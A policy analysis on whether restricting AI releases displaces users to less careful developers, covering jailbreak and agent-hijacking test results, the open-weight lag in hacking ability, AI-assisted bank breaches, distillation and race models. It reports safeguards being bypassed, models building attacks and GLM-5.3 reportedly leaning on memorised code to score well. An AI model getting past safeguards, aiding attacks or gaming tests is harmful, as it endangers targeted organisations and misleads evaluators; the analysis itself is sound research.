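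A weakness of the L1 rule is that its risk threshold rises when a rival publishes a more dangerous open-weight model, because DeepSeek's own release then adds less marginal risk. DeepSeek can then release a stronger model under standard procedures. OpenAI similarly wrote in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under either policy, one careless developer can cause more careful ones to loosen their safeguards.

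Companies in both countries have also made broader promises. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and xAI were among the 16 companies that signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed similar commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, saw growing concern about risk in China alongside rapid gains in AI ability. The promises are evidence of what the companies think they ought to do, but DeepSeek's 94% result came nine months after it signed.

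### China's rules

Chinese law is in some ways stricter than American law about what a chatbot may do. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, describes a central registry of publicly available AI products. Developers must submit documents and pass a security assessment before launch. A repost on MEXC, a cryptocurrency site, reports 3,739 registered tools from about 2,353 firms by April 2025. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, with visible labels for the audience and hidden technical marks in the file (*DeepSeek will now label all AI*).

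Remler argues that China's regulatory system is an instrument of political control rather than of safety in the Western sense. That is a fair description of much of it, since the 2023 rules require models to reflect "socialist core values" and to refuse content that subverts state power. But the assessments also let regulators stop a product before the public uses it, which no American federal agency can routinely do. The rules offer little protection against displacement because they govern public services in China. A foreign company that downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own machines needs no Chinese registration.

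In a September 2025 update to its AI Safety Governance Framework, a standards body linked to China's internet regulator warned that publishing open-weight models would "widen their impact and complicate repairs" and make it easier for criminals to train malicious models, tech360.tv reported. The framework is guidance, so a company can publish its weights without following it.

In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source, and called for AI to remain secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two. A few days before the speech, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) had reported that policy analysts thought a regulatory shift might be close. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) described the American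 and Chinese governments as tightening control over frontier models, including who may use them. In November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation.

A limit on overseas access to the best Chinese models would cut off a major destination for displaced users. DeepSeek's policy of keeping its strongest models on its own service could have the same effect without a law. Foreign users would then have to send their data to China or use older weights.

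### Whether the tests give a relative risk

The ratio of 94% to 8% is about 12, but that is not necessarily the relative risk. If it were, a restriction would lose its whole benefit once just over 8% of the activity moved to DeepSeek. In June 2026, Remler repeated the hijacking figure of 12 as a fact about DeepSeek agents in general, though it came from a year-old model that DeepSeek had since replaced.

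A refusal rate measures only one step toward harm. An attacker also needs an answer good enough to use, and can try again after a refusal. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. For these attackers, a model that never refuses is about twice as helpful as a closed model of equal ability, rather than 12 times as helpful.

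The fair comparison also depends on the restriction. If an American company adds a filter, the comparison is between Kimi K3 and the American model without that filter. If a government shuts the American model down, the comparison is with the filtered product that people were using. The table shows both comparisons for hacking, assuming that harm is proportional to the ExploitBench score, that Kimi K3 never refuses, and that attackers get past the American filter at the rates above.

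| Restriction | Who moves to Kimi K3 | Expected score at the old place | Expected score at the new place | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new filter | Any attacker | 76.2 | 32.2 | 0.4 |
| Shutdown of a filtered model | Skilled attacker (gets past the filter 50% of the time) | 38.1 | 32.2 | 0.8 |
| Shutdown of a filtered model | Casual attacker (gets past it 8% of the time) | 6.1 | 32.2 | 5.3 |

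These figures are illustrations that combine tests not designed to fit together. If the target is so poorly defended that Kimi K3 is good enough, the difference in ability doesn't matter, and the three figures rise to 1, 2 and 12.5. The worst case for hacking is therefore roughly 12, and it applies to the attackers least able to use what they get. The table also leaves out monitoring and bans, and including them would raise all the figures. The published biology tests measure how much a model answers, not whether its answers are correct, so they do not support even a rough calculation.

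Records of real misuse should be a better guide, but they are also biased. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic knew because the requests went through its servers, and it banned the accounts. The breaches at South Korean banks did come to light, but many other attacks with downloaded models could go unrecorded. A simple count of incidents would therefore make closed models look worse than they are.

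According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* documents growing use of AI for fraud, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images. These crimes need little technical ability, so a model several months behind the best is usually good enough, and the strength of refusals probably matters more than it does for advanced hacking. Grok's 3 million images came from a product with far more everyday users than any model that people have to download. An estimate of relative risk for this kind of abuse would have to account for how easily people can reach the tool they switch to, as well as how often it refuses.

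## How fast less careful developers catch up, and whether restrictions speed them up

A model with poor safeguards adds little danger while it is too weak to help cause harm, so how soon a less careful developer matches a restricted model matters as much as how often that developer's model refuses. Capability lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. It is also roughly the longest head start that a limited release can give defenders. Some critics of limited release argue that withholding a model shortens the lag, because it gives rivals customers and a reason to hurry. The opposite argument is that withholding a model lengthens the lag, because rivals learn a great deal from the models that leaders sell.

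### Measuring the lag

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first measurement of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Testers gave open-weight models the same tasks as earlier closed models, looked for the closed model that had done about as well, and counted the months between the two release dates.

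The testers used 70 narrow tasks, each of which tests a particular skill such as reverse engineering a program. Eighteen suited a technically minded beginner, 25 someone with one to three years in security, 19 a practitioner, and eight an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. The testers also used simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. These included the 32-step company network on which they later tested Kimi K3.

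| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32-step network | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI summarised this as a lag of four to seven months, which leaves out DeepSeek's poor performance on the network. It found a lag of six to ten months in earlier internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

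AISI trusts the network results less because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks. When a model stalled partway through an attack, AISI could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or had trouble sticking to a long plan. AISI tested only hacking, and it did not tune the open-weight models for the tests, so the results probably understate their abilities slightly. It also warned that the result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

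Measuring the lag in months also leaves out price. One run on the network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so someone who needs only last winter's capabilities can get them for less.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures the lag with an index that combines many hacking benchmarks. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on it, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Barry puts the lag at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*), but Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, only four to six months after those two models came out. Epoch seems to have counted back from October, when it published the comparison.

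The lag can reasonably be counted in two ways. Counting to the substitute's release date measures how long defenders had before it arrived. Counting to today measures how far behind users of open-weight models are now, and that figure grows every day until the next good open-weight release. Using the wrong one can change the figure by two months, which is a lot when the whole lag is about five.

The lag in general ability has not shrunk. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in Epoch's October 2025 analysis. CAISI found a longer lag for GLM-5.2, which it rated level overall with a model OpenAI had released six months earlier. The choice of benchmarks probably explains much of the difference. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026)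 argues that each benchmark suits models of a particular era, so a single set of tests misjudges the gap over time.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to vetted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The company expected other developers' models to gain the same ability to build complete attacks and wanted defenders to have it first, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a report by Anthropic's own researchers. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

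Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos, and that the security firm Aisle claimed to have beaten Mythos in several tests. If that is right, attackers could have found some of the 10,000 flaws anyway, and withholding the model gave less protection than that total suggests.

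Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and published the weights about two weeks later. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company gave GLM-5.2 further training instead of training a new model from scratch. It used a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces where the model earned rewards for completing tasks. Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding security flaws. GLM-5.3 also more than doubled GLM-5.2's score at exploiting them, which Z.ai had not set out to do.

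On September 17, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. Twelve days later, Fasano and colleagues reported that, like Mythos Preview, it was strong at building complete attacks without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards most of the time in the team's simulated tests, but never worked on Claude models with safeguards on.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and the finding also supports its decision to withhold Mythos Preview, so the comparison of safeguards needs confirmation from someone with less at stake. The finding on ability already has some outside confirmation, since Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on October 30 that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

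Test results differ on whether GLM-5.3 has caught up with Mythos Preview. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. By that comparison, the lag was between four and five months. On Epoch's index, Mythos Preview scored 165 to GLM-5.3's 160, and no open-weight model had matched it by late October, so the lag was already more than six months.

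In Z.ai's own tests, whether GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 depended on the benchmark. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% to Mythos 5's 83.8% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm flaws, but only 54.4% to 78% on ExploitBench, the test built on flaws in Chrome.

In October, the security research company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks with several dependent stages. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

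Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, adds that Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. That would put the lag on long attacks at up to eight months, which fits AISI's finding that open-weight models trail by more on whole networks than on narrow tasks. In a separate test of finding flaws, Irregular found that code GLM-5.3 remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined. Remembered code can make a model look better at finding flaws in well-known software than it would be in software it had never seen. Closed models also use remembered code, so it is unclear whether this makes the measured lag too short.

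The head start helped only to the extent that repairs reached users before it ended. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could work backwards from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users, and attack the flaws they repaired. Once anyone can use a model like that, a published fix can help attackers target users who have not installed it. Limited release clearly helped with those of the 10,000 flaws that defenders found in April and users had patched by August. It helped much less with the flaws still waiting for a repair in late August.

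### The South Korean bank breaches

A series of breaches at South Korean financial firms began about a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. Shinhan Bank reported on October 1 that a breach had affected about 25,000 customers, and KB Kookmin Bank, Hana Bank and BNK Busan Bank reported breaches the next day (Lee 2026, *Lee orders thorough probe into data breaches at local banks*). The stolen data included names, phone numbers, incomes, loan limits and some national registration numbers. By October 14 the financial regulator had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed records (Park 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*).

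The role of AI is less certain than the breaches themselves. The regulator called them "suspected" AI attacks. President Lee Jae Myung said AI appeared to have been used, according to CNA's *South Korea's Lee says AI appears to have been used* (2026), and the police opened an investigation.

The security company CrowdStrike gave the most specific account, summarised in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026). It described a possibly Chinese-speaking attacker, probably after money, who used a Chinese penetration-testing tool with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. Nobody had publicly identified the attacker by October 8.

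These breaches are not a clean example of harm from open weights, because Grok 4.6 is a closed model from the American company xAI. CrowdStrike's account, as Lee summarises it, does not establish which model did what, or whether the attacker would have failed without GLM-5.3. Inspectors found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they reviewed, and it may not take an exceptional attacker to breach a poorly protected firm.

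It is just as unclear whether a restriction displaced this attacker. The three models ran in separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which people can connect to other companies' models. This setup would fit someone whom Claude had refused, but also someone who liked the tool and wanted cheaper models.

Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, wrote on October 6 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in the month since its release, and cited this as a reason not to ban open models. The CrowdStrike account was in the news two days later. Even without it, a month with no public attribution was weak evidence, because no company can see what people do with a downloaded model.

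### Whether withholding the model sped rivals up

Restrictions could lead rivals to release comparable models sooner by increasing demand for them, raising rivals' revenue or prompting a national effort. There was real demand for an alternative to Mythos. The reporters Baptista and Chen wrote that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Mythos's restricted access and argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. This marketing worked because Anthropic had turned such people away.

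Revenue from displaced customers is a weaker explanation of Z.ai's progress. Customers who could not get Mythos Preview in April had no equivalent to buy, since Z.ai's best model then was GLM-5.1. The June shutdown of Fable 5 may have brought Z.ai some business, but it accounted for at most half of Z.ai's growth on OpenRouter that month, and any extra revenue would have arrived only about two months before GLM-5.3 was released.

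If Z.ai had rushed in response to either event, its releases should have come closer together. The table takes the first four models' release dates from Epoch AI's model list.

| Z.ai model | Date | Days since the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | September 30, 2025 | |
| GLM-4.7 | December 22, 2025 | 83 |
| GLM-5 | February 11, 2026 | 51 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 7, 2026 | 55 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | 70 |
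| GLM-5.3 | August 14, 2026 | 59, or about 73 to the release of the weights |

The average interval between Z.ai's releases was 63 days before GLM-5.2 and about 65 days afterwards, or a little over 70 if the last interval is counted to the release of the weights, so Z.ai kept to its schedule. The dates don't show whether Mythos Preview changed the content of the releases. Anthropic announced in April that a model could build complete attacks, and competitors learn from such an announcement that the goal is reachable and that customers want it. Z.ai may have put more security tasks into GLM-5.3's training as a result. But competitors would have learned the same things from the announcement if Anthropic had sold the model to everyone.

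A national effort takes longer to build up than the months between April and August. In the House Homeland Security Committee's report, the chairmen write that China's State Council has directed the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". State entities had also invested in Z.ai well before April, as Stanford HAI found in 2025. American policy may well have strengthened Beijing's resolve over the years, but one company's limited release is unlikely to have caused this effort.

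### What followers learn from leaders

Distillation is the main reason to think that limited release slows rivals down. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of prompts and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The stronger model's answers serve as worked examples that would be slow and expensive to make from scratch. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, but a company that a laboratory has blocked can get access through intermediaries. The House chairmen write that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts for this purpose.

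On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that, according to The Next Web, accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation is common in the industry and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competing models.

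Accounts differ on how much of the catch-up distillation explains. In November 2026 Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials had reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique. All of these people had an interest in the position they took. The "one factor" account fits GLM-5.3 better, since Z.ai describes gains from letting the model practise on tasks and rewarding success, which a developer can do without anyone else's model.

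If distillation matters even moderately, a limited release makes it harder for rivals to train on a model's answers, a benefit that arguments about displacement usually leave out. If Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on general sale in April, rivals could have started collecting its answers that month. Anthropic vetted every user, which prevented this or at least made it much harder. So even when a restriction sends some customers to a rival, the rival could lose more from the missing training material than it gains from those customers.

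Limited release protected only the withheld model from distillation, though. Anyone could buy GPT-5.5 from April, and from July 1 anyone could again use Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5. Those models' filters would have blocked much of the hacking material, but not ordinary programming. GLM-5.3's skill at exploiting flaws grew along with its general training in coding and finding flaws, so a developer distilling the available models might not have needed the blocked answers.

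Followers also learn from published research and from people who change jobs, and limited release stops neither. The House committee's third finding is that American firms help supply the data Chinese developers train on. Outsiders can count a laboratory's papers but can hardly measure the knowledge its engineers bring from previous employers.

### Chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has limited sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. These controls restrict developers who are behind rather than those in the lead. They are a better test than any limited release of whether a government can deliberately lengthen the lag.

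The restrictions have coincided with a large difference in computing power. About 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Those figures are based on where the chips are, so they exclude computing that Chinese firms rent abroad. Pukar Hamal, the chief executive of SecurityPal AI, told Axios in June that China lacked both the chips and the data to develop a competitive frontier model.

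Yet the lag in 2026 has been a matter of months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about eleven times as much computation to train GPT-5 as Moonshot AI used for Kimi K2.5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's general index, against 150 for GPT-5. Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 despite being on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which means American companies need a licence to sell it controlled technology.

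Some people conclude that the controls failed, and even helped Chinese developers by forcing them to design efficient models, as Stanford HAI suggested. Others conclude that China, with a seventh of America's computing capacity, would be level or ahead by now if it had been able to buy more chips. The figures are consistent with both views, because nobody can observe how China would have done without the controls. Training also becomes more efficient for everyone over time, so a developer who trains a comparable model six months later needs less computation even without a chip shortage.

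The chip evidence suggests that catching up generally takes far fewer resources than getting there first, so rivals can stay only a few months behind a leader with many more resources. A restriction on the leader would substantially change when rivals catch up only if it greatly changed their resources.

### The lag against the earlier trend

If the limited release of Mythos Preview had sped rivals up or slowed them down, an open-weight model should have matched it earlier or later than usual. The usual interval was four to seven months for the models that AISI tested in July. An open-weight model matched Mythos Preview after four to five months on Anthropic's comparison and after more than six months on Epoch's index. Neither result is clearly outside the usual range.

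The limited release also cannot explain why the lag in hacking fell from its 2025 range of six to ten months. AISI measured that fall by comparing GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models that were all on general sale. The lag was already falling while Anthropic and OpenAI sold their best models to almost anybody.

This leaves room for a moderate effect in either direction. If open-weight models would normally have matched Mythos Preview in six months, a match in four and a half means that something, possibly the limited release, brought the date forward by six weeks. If the normal interval was four months, the same match came two weeks late. AISI's range is three months wide, so a change of a few weeks would not be detectable within it.

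One case is not enough to separate the effect of the restriction from everything else that happened between April and August. The government switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6, and Moonshot AI published Kimi K3. Anthropic also withheld Mythos Preview because it was such a large jump, and followers may take longer to match large jumps whether or not the leader sells the model. A fairer test would use the same benchmarks to compare how long followers took to match several withheld capabilities and several that developers released normally. Z.ai could also answer part of the question by publishing when it decided to train GLM-5.3 on security flaws, because if it decided before April, Mythos Preview did not give it the idea.

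## Models of a race in which the least careful developer matters most

A restriction can leave the average capability lag unchanged and still change which developer first builds a system powerful enough to cause a disaster. If the outcome depends mainly on who builds it first, letting a careless rival overtake could add more risk than the restriction removes by making the careful developer safer. Nobody can observe such a race in advance, so researchers have studied it with mathematical models and, recently, an experiment. The models reach different conclusions about whether restraint by one developer helps, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about who can cause the disaster and how rivals respond.

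### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the first AI counts.

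Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on capability rather than on cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs.

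The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. In the first case, nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. A team that cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth s instead of s(1 − e), a gain of se. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, where n is the number of teams, and those wins are now riskier by ε. The expected gain, seε/μ, equals the expected loss, ε/n, when s = μ/(en).

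If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks because they have the least chance of winning without them. If every team knows every team's capability, the leader wins and sets its safety at Δ/e, where Δ is the gap between the two most capable teams. To match the leader's score, the second team would have to cut its own safety to Δ/e − Δ. Winning at that safety level is worth exactly as much to the second team as letting the leader win, so it has no reason to try.

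| What the teams know | Winner's safety, up to 1 | Disaster risk when μ is small |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) |
| Their own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) |

The next table works out the risk for μ = 2, using the corresponding formulas for larger μ where they apply.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
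|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Extra teams raise the danger for two reasons. A team that is one of five has less chance of winning, so it has less to lose by cutting corners. The two best teams also tend to be closer in capability when more teams compete, and a close race forces the leader to take risks. Information adds to the danger because learning that it is weak, or that a rival is just behind, gives a team a new reason to take risks.

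Both results have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability, enmity (e) is 0.5 and skill matters a great deal (μ = 4), going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take big risks and all five are unlikely to be weak. When μ and e are both low, giving teams full information can be safer than telling them only their own capability. With two teams, μ = 0.4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 73% with full information and 82% with private information, but it is lowest, at 60%, with no information.

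Armstrong and colleagues did not model a restriction on one team, but one is easy to add to their full-information case. If enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.6 ahead in capability, the leader's win would be 60% safe. A restriction that lowers the leader's capability by 0.2 cuts this to 40%. Lowering it by 0.9 puts the rival 0.3 ahead, and the rival's win is only 30% safe. Lowering it by 1.4 puts the rival 0.8 ahead, and the rival's win is 80% safe, which is better than before the restriction. No team in this model is careless by nature, so a restriction does harm only if it makes the race closer, whichever team ends up ahead.

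### A careful developer and a careless one

The usual argument about displacement assumes that some developers are more careful than others, regardless of the state of the race. Suppose that a win by the careful developer is safe 95% of the time and a win by the careless one 70% of the time. If the careful developer has a 70% chance of winning, the risk of disaster is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 30% = 12.5%.

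If a restriction binds only the careful developer, cuts its chance of winning to 50% and changes nothing else, the risk rises to 17.5%. If the restriction instead raises that developer's safety to 99% and cuts its chance of winning only to 60%, the risk is 12.6%, almost the same as before the restriction.

| Case | Careful developer's chance of winning | Careful developer's safety | Risk if only the winner can cause a disaster | Risk if either developer can |
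|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 70% | 95% | 12.5% | 33.5% |
| Lead lost, no safety gained | 50% | 95% | 17.5% | 33.5% |
| Some lead lost, safety gained | 60% | 99% | 12.6% | 30.7% |

The break-even condition explains these results. The relative risk is 6, because a win by the careless developer is six times as likely to end in disaster as a win by the careful one. The displacement rate is 1, because the race always has exactly one winner, so any chance of winning that the careful developer loses goes to its rival. Each point that moves therefore adds a lot of risk, and the restriction lowers total risk only if it makes the careful developer's remaining chance of winning safe enough to offset the increase. In the last row of the table, ten points of winning chance move to the careless developer, which adds 2.5 points of risk. The careful developer keeps sixty points, and its chance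 of causing disaster if it wins falls by four percentage points, which removes 2.4.

In the last column, both developers finish and either system can cause the disaster, independently of the other. The risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.70 = 33.5%, whatever order they finish in. A restriction that only removes the careful developer's lead does no harm, and one that makes that developer safer helps only a little, because most of the danger comes from the other developer.

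Reality may lie between these two worlds. Suppose the loser also finishes its system with probability q, whichever developer loses. The risk in the last row of the table then falls below the risk without the restriction once q passes about 3.4%. Because that threshold is so low, the near-tie at 12.5% and 12.6% would become a clear gain in almost any world where the loser has a real chance of finishing. The risk in the middle row stays higher than the risk without the restriction unless the loser is certain to finish.

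### The unilateralist's curse

A similar result about the least careful actor holds in a model without a race. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several agents who can each take an action that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All want what is best for the world. Each estimates the value of the action, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful, it still happens whenever at least one agent overestimates its value enough to make the estimate positive.

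The chance that at least one agent wrongly acts is 1 − F^N, where N is the number of agents and F is the chance that a given agent correctly holds back. Suppose the true value of acting is −1 and the errors in the agents' estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent would then wrongly act about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with five it is 58%. The outcome can be bad even when the agents' average judgment is good, because the most optimistic agent decides.

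If a restriction stops one of five such agents who was about to act, there is a 50% chance that one of the other four acts anyway, so the displacement rate is 50%. The harm is the same whoever acts, so the relative risk is 1 and half the restriction's benefit remains. In this model, displacement can reduce the benefit of restricting one agent but cannot make the restriction counterproductive.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position hold back more than their own judgment suggests. They can pool their evidence, defer to others, or take into account that their decision matters only if everyone else has decided not to act. Under assumptions similar to those above, four agents should each act only if their estimate exceeds 1, instead of 0. If all four do this, the chance of the mistake falls from about 50% to 9%. If only one does, it falls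 to 42%.

Publishing an AI model's weights fits this description well, since one developer can do it alone and nobody can undo it. But two of the theoretical model's assumptions are doubtful for AI. Developers read the same safety evaluations, so their errors are probably not independent, and if they all made the same error, the number of developers would not matter. They also have commercial reasons to release, which would make the problem worse than the model predicts. A reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects to the principle itself and notes that Bostrom's team conceded that the historical record does not support it.

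The curse also works in reverse. If any one of several agents can block something good, the most pessimistic agent decides whether it happens, so it happens too rarely. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a treaty that takes effect only if every signatory ratifies it. An agreement to restrain AI could fail this way even if every government wanted what was best for the world.

### Rules about safety

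None of the models so far includes enforcement. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) asks when enforcing safety would improve on what competitors do by themselves. In its model, teams race over multiple rounds and choose in each round to develop safely or unsafely. Unsafe development costs less and is faster by a factor s, but a team that always works unsafely faces a probability p of a setback that destroys its gains. The researchers simulated a population of 100 teams that met in pairs and tended to copy the strategy earning the most.

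In a short race, the final prize matters far more than anything a team earns along the way. If all teams work unsafely, they finish s times as fast but keep the gains with probability only 1 − p, so they would all be better off working safely when p is above 1 − 1/s. However, safe behaviour spreads only if p is above a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3s), because an unsafe team wins the whole prize against a safe one, while two teams that behave alike share it.

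If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the two risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, Han and colleagues find that enforcing safety lowers welfare, because the benefit of speed outweighs the occasional setback. Between the thresholds, all teams would be better off if they were safe, but they end up unsafe, so enforcing safety helps. Above 78%, teams behave safely without a rule. With more than two teams, the middle zone grows and the zone where teams choose safety without a rule disappears. One unsafe team in a large group is enough to win the prize, so staying safe rarely benefits a team.

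In long races, everyday earnings matter more than the distant prize, and most teams work safely. Over some range of risks, they are more cautious than is good for them, and encouraging risk raises welfare, defined as the average payoff of the teams themselves. Han and colleagues checked that their short-race results hold when the competitors share a setback. But an AI disaster could also harm billions of people who are not in the race, and counting them would shrink the range of risks over which safety rules reduce welfare.

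Under the same payoffs, if a rule binds only one of two teams in a short race, that team loses the prize, as critics of unilateral rules expect. But the rule doesn't increase the risk of a setback, because an unsafe team is equally risky whether or not its rival is bound. If each unsafe team has an independent 60% chance of a setback, the rule lowers the chance of at least one setback from 84% to 60%, because only one team is still taking risks. If only the winner's setback matters, the risk stays at 60%.

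*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a model in which a partial rule can lower safety without a race. A general-purpose developer builds an AI system to some level of safety, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

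For example, suppose each unit of safety in the final product brings in 2 units of revenue, which the companies split equally, and each company's costs equal the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, the product reaches a safety level of 1, and each company earns 0.75. Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.9. The developer can stop spending on safety, since the specialist has to make up the difference. The specialist complies because it still makes a small profit. The developer's profit rises to 0.9, the specialist's falls to 0.09, and the product's safety falls from 1 to 0.9.

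Setting a minimum for both companies avoids this. If the developer has to reach 0.6 and the finished product 1.2, safety rises to 1.2 and each company earns 0.84, more than without any rule. Neither would choose to spend that much on its own, because half the revenue from its spending goes to the other. Laufer and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger simulation with three specialists, where a weak rule for only the specialists lowered safety in two of the three fields.

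This matters for displacement because a government can usually regulate the companies that sell AI products to its citizens but not a foreign developer whose AI system those companies adapt. The danger is greatest when the foreign developer was spending a good deal on safety to please its customers, because it then has more spending to withdraw. The model also assumes that customers notice and pay for safety, which is much more plausible for a medical chatbot that gives wrong answers than for an AI system that could help a stranger build a weapon.

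### Races in which developers choose their pace

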